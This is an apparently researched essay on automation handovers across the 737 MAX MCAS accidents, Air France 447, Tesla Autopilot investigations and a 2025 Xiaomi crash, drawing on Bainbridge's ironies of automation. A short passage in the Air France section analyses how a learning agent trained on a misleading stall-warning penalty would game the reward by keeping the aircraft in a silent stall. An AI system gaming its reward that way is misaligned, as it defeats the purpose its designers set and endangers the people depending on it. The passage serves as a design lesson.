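The crew needed to trim the aircraft fully before using the cutout if it was to be easy to fly afterwards, and MCAS could interrupt them five seconds after any pause in trimming. Governments disputed whether the crew should have managed this. The Ethiopian investigators' final report blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), and French and American investigators objected. In comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. It wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its pilots.

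The objection has some merit, since the pilots would have had to pull much less hard on the control column if they had held the trim switch for a few more seconds before cutting off the electric trim. But regulators had required only written instructions, not formal training, and the pilots had to apply them for the first time near the ground, during a false stall warning.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

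When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and follow memorised procedures where those applied. Boeing used these assumptions across all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. The KNKT adds that Boeing allowed three seconds for a response.

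Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots had no shaking column and no airspeed or altitude warnings. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim out each movement. The five-second reset relied on the same assumption, so the safety assessment could not expose the flaw in the design.

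Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the category below "hazardous". According to the KNKT, the probability of a major failure can be as high as one in 100,000, but that of a hazardous failure must be below one in 10 million, a limit that generally requires two sensors. The lower rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. It also meant that Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis, which could have identified that sensor as a single point of failure.

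The Lion Air captain's reactions only partly matched the assumptions. When MCAS first activated, he pulled on the column in under two seconds, but he did not trim until MCAS had run for ten seconds. The KNKT concluded that the pilots were reacting to the force on the column rather than to MCAS itself, and considered the slower trimming understandable. The NTSB also criticised the FAA for letting manufacturers make such assumptions without clear guidance on how several simultaneous alerts affect a pilot's response.

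Boeing held that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure (Koenig and Krisher, *Safety board*, Associated Press, 2019). The evening crew's flight partly supports this, since the procedure worked, but it also shows that diagnosis could be slow even with a third pilot watching.

### The redesign

In October 2019, while regulators were still reviewing the new software, Boeing described three changes to MCAS:

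- It would turn on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed.
- It would activate only once in response to a false reading.
- Its total effect would always stay within a limit that pilots could override with the control column.

The first change prevents a single faulty sensor from activating MCAS. The two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and 59 degrees on Ethiopian 302, so comparing them would have kept MCAS off on both flights. The third change limits how far repeated MCAS commands can add up, so pilots could still hold the nose up even if they never trimmed.

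The second change corrects the response to the override by requiring the software to keep a record. The original MCAS activated the twenty-sixth time just as it had the first, although the pilots had opposed nearly every activation in between. Their inputs were good evidence that something was wrong, but the reset discarded it, while any nose-down stabiliser movement they had not undone remained. Unlike the Nagoya autopilot, MCAS stopped each time the pilots overrode it, yet it still put the aircraft beyond control. A system that keeps no record of being overridden can therefore be as dangerous as one that opposes the override.

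Pilots trim routinely when they fly by hand, so if any press of the trim switch had disabled MCAS for the rest of the flight, the function would have been missing in the steep manoeuvres for which Boeing built it. The redesign instead makes repeat activation depend on whether the triggering condition has cleared. Dan Elwell of the FAA, quoted by Air101 (2019), said that MCAS could operate only once unless the problem had been "completely resolved". If a sensor is stuck at a false reading, the condition never clears, and the pilot has to correct the trim only once.

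## Air France 447: an autopilot disconnect that surprised its crew

The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 switched itself off, whereas the automation at Nagoya and on the 737 MAX kept moving the stabiliser against the pilots. The danger on Flight 447 came from the state of the aircraft when the autopilot handed it over. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when it lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic. It hit the sea 4 minutes 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorders, which took almost two years to find.

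An airliner calculates its speed partly from the pressure of the oncoming air, which enters forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. Ice crystals probably blocked the A330's three probes, a fault that usually clears by itself in a minute or two. At 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and the automatic throttle disconnected within seconds. The captain had left the cockpit eight minutes earlier to rest. The less experienced of the two co-pilots at the controls was flying.

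### What the pilots inherited

Pilots steer the A330 with side-sticks that send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation the computers also limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers rejected the conflicting airspeed readings, they switched to a reduced mode called alternate law, which removed this limit and left only a stall warning.

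In alternate law, forward and backward movements of the stick worked almost as before, but sideways movements acted directly on the control surfaces, so the pilot had to correct any roll himself. In a conventional aircraft losing speed at a constant height, the pilot has to pull back more and more, which is a clue that a stall is approaching. The A330 in alternate law doesn't provide this clue, because it can slow all the way to a stall with nobody touching the stick.

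The automatic throttle had just been slowing the aircraft slightly because of turbulence. When the throttle disconnected, a function called thrust lock held the engines at 84 per cent on their power scale, although level flight needed 95 per cent. The pilot released the lock about 13 seconds later.

The computers had detected a sudden fall in measured speed, but the central warning display listed only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. The display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could lead a crew to fear flying too fast. Meanwhile, an altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

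### From the disconnection to the stall

The aircraft rolled about 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying announced that he had the controls, then moved the stick left and back. He swung it from side to side, almost to the stops, and kept pulling back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon. The climb rate reached 7,000 feet per minute, which was possible at that height only by losing speed.

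The BEA could not establish why he kept pulling. The blocked probes had made the altimeter show a false loss of about 300 feet, which may have prompted the first pull. He had also wanted to climb out of the cloud before the autopilot disconnected, and he may have feared overspeed. A stall warning sounded twice, briefly, and the other co-pilot asked what it was. When that co-pilot noticed the climb and told him to descend, he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

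At 02:10:51 the stall warning started again, this time for 54 seconds. The pilot applied full thrust and pulled back. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three airspeed displays agreed again, at 185 knots, so the original fault had lasted about a minute. But by then the aircraft was leaving the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly. It peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

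As at Nagoya, the stabiliser moved a long way without anyone remarking on it. It went from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there until the end of the flight. Here the automatic trim was following the pilot's inputs rather than opposing them.

The flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's main display that show where to point the aircraft to follow a chosen path, also came back automatically. After the disconnection, the autopilot and automatic throttle would resume only if a pilot pressed a button, but the bars vanished when the speed readings disagreed and reappeared whenever two of them matched. At 02:10:26 they returned with a target of climbing at 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate the aircraft had reached three seconds earlier. By the time of the long stall warning, the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and the bars indicated that the pilot should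 raise the nose slightly. The BEA thought he had probably tried to follow them.

Other cues also suggested that the aircraft was not stalling. As the probes cleared, the measured speed rose suddenly, so an arrow on the display indicated acceleration. A stalling wing shakes the aircraft, and pilots often associate such shaking with excessive speed. Fifty-one seconds into the warning, the pilot said he had the impression of speed, then cut the thrust to idle.

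The captain returned at about 02:11:42. The aircraft was near 35,000 feet, close to its altitude when he left, but it was falling at 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and tried everything. The stall warning stopped within seconds of his arrival.

### A warning that stopped as the stall deepened

The sensors that measure angle of attack need enough air flowing past them. To prevent false alarms, Airbus had designed the system to treat their readings as invalid when all the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, and without a valid reading the stall warning could not sound. If α is the angle of attack, α* the warning threshold and *v* the measured speed, the rule was in essence:

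warning on if α > α* and *v* ≥ 60 knots

The stall warning could therefore be silent either because the aircraft was flying normally or because it was so deeply stalled that its speed readings had dropped too low to be valid. In such a deep stall, lowering the nose, which is the correct response, could restart the warning, and raising the nose could silence it. When the pilot lowered the nose at about 02:12:17, the angle of attack fell, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

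The stall warning restarted ten times after 02:11:45. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. Two occasions are too few to show that he had learned from this to pull back, especially as he had already been doing so before the warning first stopped. The BEA thought recovery was by then doubtless impossible, so the reversed signal probably did not cause the crash. It did make the captain's task harder, because he had missed the start of the sequence.

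The same signal would mislead a learning agent. Suppose a policy trains in a simulator that deducts 1 point for each second of stall warning and scores nothing else. If it starts in the silent stall, it loses no points by staying there. Lowering the nose triggers perhaps 20 seconds of warning before normal flight resumes, so the policy scores highest by keeping the nose up.

Adding a large penalty for crashing helps only if the policy gives enough weight to later outcomes. Suppose a crash two minutes away carries a penalty of 1,000 points. If the policy discounts future penalties by 1 per cent per second, the crash counts for about 300 points against 18 for the period of warning, so the policy lowers the nose. If it discounts them by 10 per cent per second, the crash counts for 0.003 points against about 9, so the policy keeps the warning silent. A learner has to connect the crash with a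 choice made long before it, and an airline crew never gets a second attempt from which to learn that connection.

A better signal would distinguish "no stall" from "no valid reading", or keep the warning on until valid data showed that the stall had ended. The BEA suggested that in some conditions a stall warning that never switches off might help. Such a design would produce more false alarms, which lead crews to ignore real warnings.

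### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had described this kind of handover 26 years earlier. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. The operator then spends most of the time watching and must take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work demands more skill than usual.

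Automation also removes the practice that this skill requires. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the judgement of how much to do and when, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used.

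Even a skilled operator needs time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must act at once has only minimal information. Closer monitoring does not solve this problem, because vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot sustain visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

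The roll oscillations on Flight 447 closely resemble the novice's swings in those studies, although the BEA also attributed them to surprise and the unfamiliar control law. Judging by the crew's records, long-haul flying gives pilots little practice at flying by hand. In the previous six months, the three pilots had logged 918 flying hours between them and made 43 landings, about one for every 21 hours. Landings are only a rough guide to time spent flying by hand, and neither the BEA nor Bainbridge measured how much the skills of these or any other airline pilots had declined.

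The two co-pilots had probably never acquired some of the skills they needed. In their simulator stall training, which took place at around 10,000 feet, they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Low-altitude exercises do not teach how small the margin is in cruise, where the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the warning. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in the 2008–09 training season, but in that exercise the speeds only disagreed, without the stream of messages that appeared over the Atlantic.

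The exercises also lacked surprise. According to the BEA, an unexpected alarm during a quiet cruise can cause abrupt movements and use up the attention needed for diagnosis. People under a heavy workload may also fail to take in a sound that conflicts with what they see. A 2011 electrophysiological study by Scannella, which the BEA cites, seems to confirm this for a piloting task. That could explain why nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning, but the recordings cannot show whether the pilots failed to hear it or didn't believe it.

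Bainbridge also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. The A330's autopilot met that standard in one respect, since nobody could miss the alarm. But the alarm drew attention to the disconnection and away from the airspeed readings that had caused it. An obvious handover can therefore leave a person unaware of what has failed.

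### Pilot inputs or the handover

A simulation provides the best evidence that the pilot's inputs were decisive. The BEA first reproduced the flight using the recorded stick and thrust movements, adding gusts until the model matched the flight recorder data, and then removed the pilot's inputs. The simulated aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The model was not valid in a stall, so the comparison covers only about the first 50 seconds after the disconnection, but that was long enough to show that the loss of the autopilot did not itself cause the climb.

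Other crews had also coped with losing reliable airspeed in cruise. The investigators studied thirteen earlier cases on A330s or closely related A340s. The autopilot disconnected in all thirteen, and the stall warning sounded in nine. Apart from some deliberate descents, the crews stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. On another A330, in 2003, both pilots pulled up after the disconnection, one of them as far as the stick would go, but they pushed down strongly when the stall warning sounded and stayed within 600 feet of their altitude.

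Yet none of the thirteen crews appears to have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which included switching off the flight directors. Almost all the crews who heard the stall warning in such events found it surprising and irrelevant. Flight 447's crew therefore responded mostly as the surviving crews did, except that the pilot kept making nose-up inputs.

The thirteen safe outcomes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If each such event had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a crash, all thirteen would still end safely about a quarter of the time. The cases were also not a random sample, because the investigators chose those with enough data. The fairest reading is that the pilot's inputs caused the stall, and that the handover made a serious error likely enough that some crew would eventually make one, which could be fatal without the stall protection.

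French courts disagreed about how responsible Airbus and Air France were for the crash. In April 2023 a lower court found that both companies had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). On 21 May 2026 an appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter, fined each the maximum of €225,000 and held them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). The court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe", citing known probe icing and inadequate training (Airways, *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*). Airbus planned to appeal (Al Jazeera, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, 2026). "Solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account, which includes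 the pilots' inputs in the chain of events, although the BEA does not assign legal blame.

### Fixing the probe and training the crew

Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes could ice up. They had begun fitting new ones on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The European regulator had reviewed earlier icing events and decided not to make the replacement compulsory. The BEA explains that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities believed the unreliable-airspeed procedure contained the risk. Like Boeing with MCAS, they relied on a response that pilots were not giving in practice.

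The BEA issued 41 recommendations on pilot training, simulators, cockpit design, certification, and search and rescue. It also questioned whether flight directors should reappear automatically, and argued that a visual stall warning would help pilots who had misunderstood their situation. Air France changed its aircraft equipment and crew training after the accident.

Bainbridge had already pointed out that training is limited because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. She recommended teaching general strategies and using simulators to present rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators get the least practice in ordinary work. Flight 447's crew had about 46 seconds to apply their training between the disconnection and the long stall warning, far more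 than a driver has when a car's automation disengages just before an impact.

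## Driver assistance: late disengagement and partial override

In a group of Tesla crashes that US regulators studied, Autopilot stopped controlling the car on average less than one second before impact. Autopilot is driver assistance, so the driver must supervise it throughout. It combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. These functions can stop separately, which creates a second hazard because a driver can switch off the steering without noticing while the car holds its speed.

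### Control that ended just before impact

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles attending earlier crashes. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA22-002). The document that opened the analysis, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), examines sixteen crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles, all on motorway-type roads. On average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact".

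Where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds. At 110 km/h a car covers about 245 metres in that time. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and then braked firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, would stop in about 115 metres.

More detailed data existed for eleven of the crashes. No driver in these crashes took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all eleven cars had registered hands on the wheel. Nine of the cars gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all during that period of Autopilot use. As measured by the cars, most of these drivers were meeting Autopilot's requirements for driver engagement.

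If Autopilot had stayed on and braked hard for the final 0.8 seconds, it would have slowed the car by roughly 20 km/h. That could have made some injuries less severe, but a car travelling at motorway speed would still have hit the fire engine. The larger failure is that neither the car nor the driver responded earlier in those eight seconds, while there was room to stop.

### Did Autopilot switch off to avoid blame?

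The 2022 finding added to public suspicion of Tesla. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that the finding called into question the crash reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had circulated to clear Autopilot of blame. Some people go further and suspect that Tesla programmed Autopilot to turn off when a crash became unavoidable, so that the company could truthfully say the system was off at impact.

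NHTSA did not explain why control ended in each crash, and an average for sixteen crashes does not show how much the timing varied. If Autopilot had stopped 1.5 seconds before impact in eight crashes and at the moment of impact in the other eight, the average would be 0.75 seconds. At least three ordinary causes could produce such an average.

One possible cause of late disengagement is the driver, because pressing the brake ends Autopilot and a driver who looks up late will brake late. The eleven detailed records show no evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, but they do not establish whether drivers acted in the last two seconds. NHTSA later examined driver responses in 135 Autopilot incidents. In 82 per cent of them the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78 per cent the same was true of steering. The figures do not separate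 drivers who never responded from those who responded in the last second, so they cannot show how many disengagements drivers caused.

Another possible explanation for the late disengagements is automatic emergency braking, a separate function that brakes when a collision is imminent. It intervened in about half of the sixteen crashes. Emergency braking is designed to act late because braking hard for a false alarm on a motorway can cause a crash. If it takes priority over Autopilot, a log would show Autopilot's control ending at about the time emergency braking began.

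Autopilot may also have disengaged because it had no valid plan left. Lane centring needs a visible, clear lane, and a parked fire engine can both hide the lane and block it. Engineers commonly write software to hand control to the person when its inputs stop making sense, as the A330's computers did when the airspeed readings disagreed. This explanation is plausible, but NHTSA published nothing that tests it.

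To distinguish these causes from deliberate blame avoidance, investigators would need to know why Autopilot disengaged in each crash. Suspicion would be justified if Autopilot regularly disengaged at a fixed interval before a predicted collision and no driver input, emergency braking or internal fault explained it. Nobody has published evidence of such a pattern. Tesla also has little motive to avoid blame from regulators this way, because NHTSA counted all sixteen crashes as Autopilot crashes, and Tesla itself had identified two of them in answer to the agency's questions. A company could still mislead the public by announcing that Autopilot was off at impact, whatever the reason it disengaged.

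### Counting crashes by time window

A time window in NHTSA's crash-reporting rules guards against that kind of statement. Since June 2021, the agency's Standing General Order has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving automation. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* explains that the order covers crashes in which the system was active at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. A crash is therefore still covered if the system disengages 0.8 seconds before impact. At 110 km/h, the system would have to disengage more than 900 metres before impact to fall outside the window.

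Such a wide window also includes crashes that the automation did not cause. A driver may have switched the system off 20 seconds earlier and then hit something unaided, or another car may have run into a Tesla that was driving properly. A report under the order is therefore a reason to examine a crash and does not assign fault. When NHTSA reviewed 956 alleged Autopilot crashes, it set aside 489, including 165 in which another vehicle was at fault and 81 that were unrelated to Autopilot or in which the system was not fully engaged.

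A reporting window, however long, misses crashes that the manufacturer never hears about. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla largely receives crash data by mobile connection only when an airbag or a similar explosive-driven device fires. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in the US. Carmakers without such connections often depend on customers' claims, so they may hear of even fewer crashes. NHTSA therefore did not base its conclusions on a simple comparison of crash counts between makes.

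### The recall and the closing findings

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with any version of Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged in its filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse, and its remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA closed its investigation, EA22-002, the following April. The closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), puts the number of cars under investigation at about 2.03 million.

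The 467 crashes that remained after NHTSA's exclusions fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal.
- In 145, the car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react in 59 of them, including 19 with more than ten seconds, and less than two seconds in only eight.

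NHTSA wrote in 2022 that driver misuse, which those figures seem to show, does not rule out a defect if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. Its closing analysis found that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving. Bainbridge's point about monitoring applies here too, since a person watching a system that nearly always works will not watch well for long. On the day it closed the case, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

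### Xiaomi, March 2025: from warning to impact

A crash in China left a more precise record of a late handover. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. Roadworks had diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car was in Xiaomi's Navigate on Autopilot mode. Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reproduces the log that the company released.

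| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Prompt to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Obstacle warning; the car starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes control, steers left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Driver steers slightly right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Car hits the barrier |
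| 22:44:28 | Emergency call system triggers |

The driver had two to four seconds between the warning and the barrier, and took about one second to take control. Xiaomi estimated the impact speed at 97 km/h. Judging from the two speeds, the car was between 60 and 120 metres from the barrier when it gave the warning. Stopping from 116 km/h takes about 97 metres with a one-second reaction and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. Full braking might therefore have avoided the crash if the distance was near the top of that range, but not if it was near the bottom.

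Xiaomi is an interested party, and the car's owner, whose fiancée died in the crash, told a Chinese newspaper that he was sceptical of the company's account. But if the log is right, automated control ended a second or two before impact because a person grabbed the wheel. Someone who knew only the length of that interval might have suspected that the software disengaged on its own.

In its first statement, the company stressed that the car had earlier warned the driver about having hands off the wheel (Fortune, 2025). That warning came more than seven minutes before the obstacle alert. It might have made the driver more attentive, but it did not mention a barrier.

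Within weeks, in April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to test driver assistance rigorously and avoid exaggerated marketing, according to Caixin Global (2025). In September Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* quotes the market regulator as saying that the system could fail to recognise, warn of or handle certain extreme situations, raising the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in promptly.

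The ministry also published a draft mandatory standard that month. *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* (Li, 2025) reported that the draft was meant to curb marketing phrases such as "zero takeover". The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers data recording, the driver interface, user instructions and training, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) notes that the ministry began drafting the standard in 2024, before the crash.

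The version submitted for approval in April 2026 requires the car to monitor continuously whether the driver's hands are off the wheel and eyes off the road. Warnings must escalate from a prompt to an immediate takeover demand. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* reports that manufacturers would have 13 months after the effective date to bring newly approved models into compliance and 25 months for models already on sale, so some existing models would not have to comply until early 2029.

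### How long a takeover takes

Two to four seconds is close to the time people typically need just to begin responding. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves within limits and prompt the driver to take over when those limits are reached. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a small turn of the wheel or a press of the brake past 10 per cent of its travel.

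In one review's analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In a separate set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Drivers take over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when a demanding distraction, such as a mental task, occupies them. Simulator results can also differ considerably from those in real cars.

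Drivers still need time to bring the situation under control after their first input. In the simulator experiment *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, thirty people each drove 18 scenarios. They took 3.12 seconds on average to react, and neither visibility nor the gap to the car ahead significantly affected that time. The gap and the behaviour of the car ahead did affect how long drivers then needed to regain control.

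The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because some drivers take much longer than average to respond. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, as such data often do. A three-second warning would be too short for 38 per cent of drivers, a five-second warning for 13 per cent, and a ten-second warning for about 1 per cent. If warnings are much longer, drivers may treat them as false alarms, according to Liang and colleagues.

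International rules for automated driving include a margin of roughly this size. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h and allow the driver to do something else. When the driver must take over again, the system issues a transition demand and switches off whatever the driver was watching on the car's screens. If the driver does not respond, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally stops the car. The system must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before beginning that manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has failed severely.

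Ten seconds is nearly four times the average of 2.72 seconds, though shorter than the slowest study's mean. The margin matters less than what the system does when it runs out. Regulation 157 requires the system to keep driving throughout the transition and to act if nobody takes over. In the sixteen crashes, Autopilot disengaged while the car was still moving at speed.

Takeover studies mostly measure people who were allowed to look away, so they apply only partly to Autopilot and Xiaomi's system. Both were driver assistance, so in principle their drivers were already supervising and needed no transition time. The studies show how drivers are likely to perform once they have come to treat assistance as automated driving, as many of the drivers in NHTSA's files seem to have done.

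Drivers do not always have ten seconds to take over. The regulation lists roadworks, bad weather and a load falling from a truck among the unplanned events that require a transition demand. At 116 km/h a car covers 320 metres in ten seconds, which may be further than its sensors can detect a barrier. The regulation therefore requires the system itself to make an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

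A system can warn the driver only if it recognises that it needs help. NHTSA is investigating whether Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more capable driver assistance, can do that. It opened the inquiry in 2024 after crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which FSD had not alerted the driver to take control. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reported that NHTSA raised the inquiry in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, a step that makes a recall possible. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) drew attention to new federal filings on deaths in cars with Autopilot or FSD reportedly engaged. The public records are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell when the system's control ended or why.

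### Steering off, speed still on

In all four makes in the insurance institute's survey, braking ends the support, while pressing the accelerator overrides it only until the driver releases the pedal. The makes differ over steering, which in some cars cancels one function and leaves another running. In a Tesla, steering past the limit cancels Autosteer but not the cruise control. NHTSA believes that drivers in the 111 accidental-override crashes did this without meaning to or without realising it. Some turned the wheel hard enough to cross the override threshold, and others made several small inputs that together changed the car's heading. The cruise control kept holding the speed, so one of the clearest signs of working automation remained. The override was also partial at Nagoya, where the first officer overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot stayed on and kept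 moving the stabiliser.

The car does not need long to leave its lane. If it is travelling at 110 km/h and points 2 degrees away from the lane's direction, it moves sideways at

30.6 × sin 2° ≈ 1.07 metres per second

A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in 0.84 seconds. NHTSA studied 55 of the 111 crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the steering override.

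None of the 111 crashes was fatal. They also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how often drivers cancelled Autosteer by accident and then regained control. And NHTSA inferred from logs and video that drivers were unaware of the change, which is weaker evidence than asking them. Even so, the crashes fill a gap in the survey, which could not show whether Tesla owners' mistaken belief that lane centring stays on mattered on the road, because more than a hundred cars left the road in circumstances where that belief would have been dangerous.

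The cancel threshold is a designed response, and its difficulty lies in the sharp edge. In simplified form, suppose lane centring applies a correcting torque *T* until the driver's own torque *D* reaches a limit *L*:

system's torque = *T* if *D* < *L*; otherwise 0 until the driver reactivates it

If steering assistance cancels at a limit of 3 newton-metres, the driver feels its full resistance at 2.9 and none at 3.1. The assistance does not return when the driver stops applying force. Many cars also check for hands by sensing a slight turning force on the wheel. In these cars, a driver who is prompted to hold the wheel and tugs it too firmly can cancel the steering assistance.

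### Lane centring that tolerates the driver

A gentler rule reduces the system's torque as the driver's grows, and restores it as the driver lets go:

system's torque = *T* × (1 − *D*/*L*) for *D* up to *L*, and 0 above it

At half the limit, the system contributes half its usual torque. Once the driver relaxes, it returns to its usual torque without needing to be reactivated. Real systems are more complicated, but NHTSA found the same broad contrast when it test-drove Autopilot and competing systems. Autopilot resisted manual steering and then deactivated. The other systems suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it without any further action from the driver. NHTSA thought that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

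The insurance institute's survey supports the same conclusion, with owners of tolerant systems less likely to say they would pass a weaving trailer with their hands off the wheel. But people choose their cars, so Tesla and Nissan owners may differ in ways unrelated to steering torque. The makes also differ in their displays, attention checks and marketing. A cleaner test would randomly assign drivers to one rule or the other in the same model of car, then record how often they steer and misjudge the mode.

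Tolerance also has drawbacks. If a driver swerves around debris that the car has not detected, lane centring that returns too early will steer the car back toward it. The driver may also find it harder to tell how much the system is doing when both are steering. A clean switch-off avoids both problems if the driver notices it. Judging by the 111 crashes, a design should not depend on the driver noticing, so the better choice is probably support that returns gradually, with a clear signal and a limit on its steering force.

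### Katy, June 2026: a fully pressed accelerator

Pressing the accelerator creates a different problem, because the car speeds up while the rest of the automation may stay on. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that the self-driving software had been on.

The NTSB reported in its first findings, published in July, that the driver engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100 per cent (*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, 2026). The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The car went straight on and was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The weather was clear, the road dry and the light good.

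Those findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Tesla's head of AI had given a similar account on social media three days after the crash. He put the speed at 73 mph and added that the pedal was still down after the impact, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, took the NTSB's report to suggest that the software was not to blame, which is fair as an explanation of the car's speed.

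Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter and made further claims that the NTSB has not adopted. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) describes court documents alleging that the pedal reached the floor within six seconds, that nobody touched the brake and that the car had no mechanical fault. According to the documents, the driver said he had passed out, and tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. The documents also cite internet searches for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". A court has yet to test these allegations.

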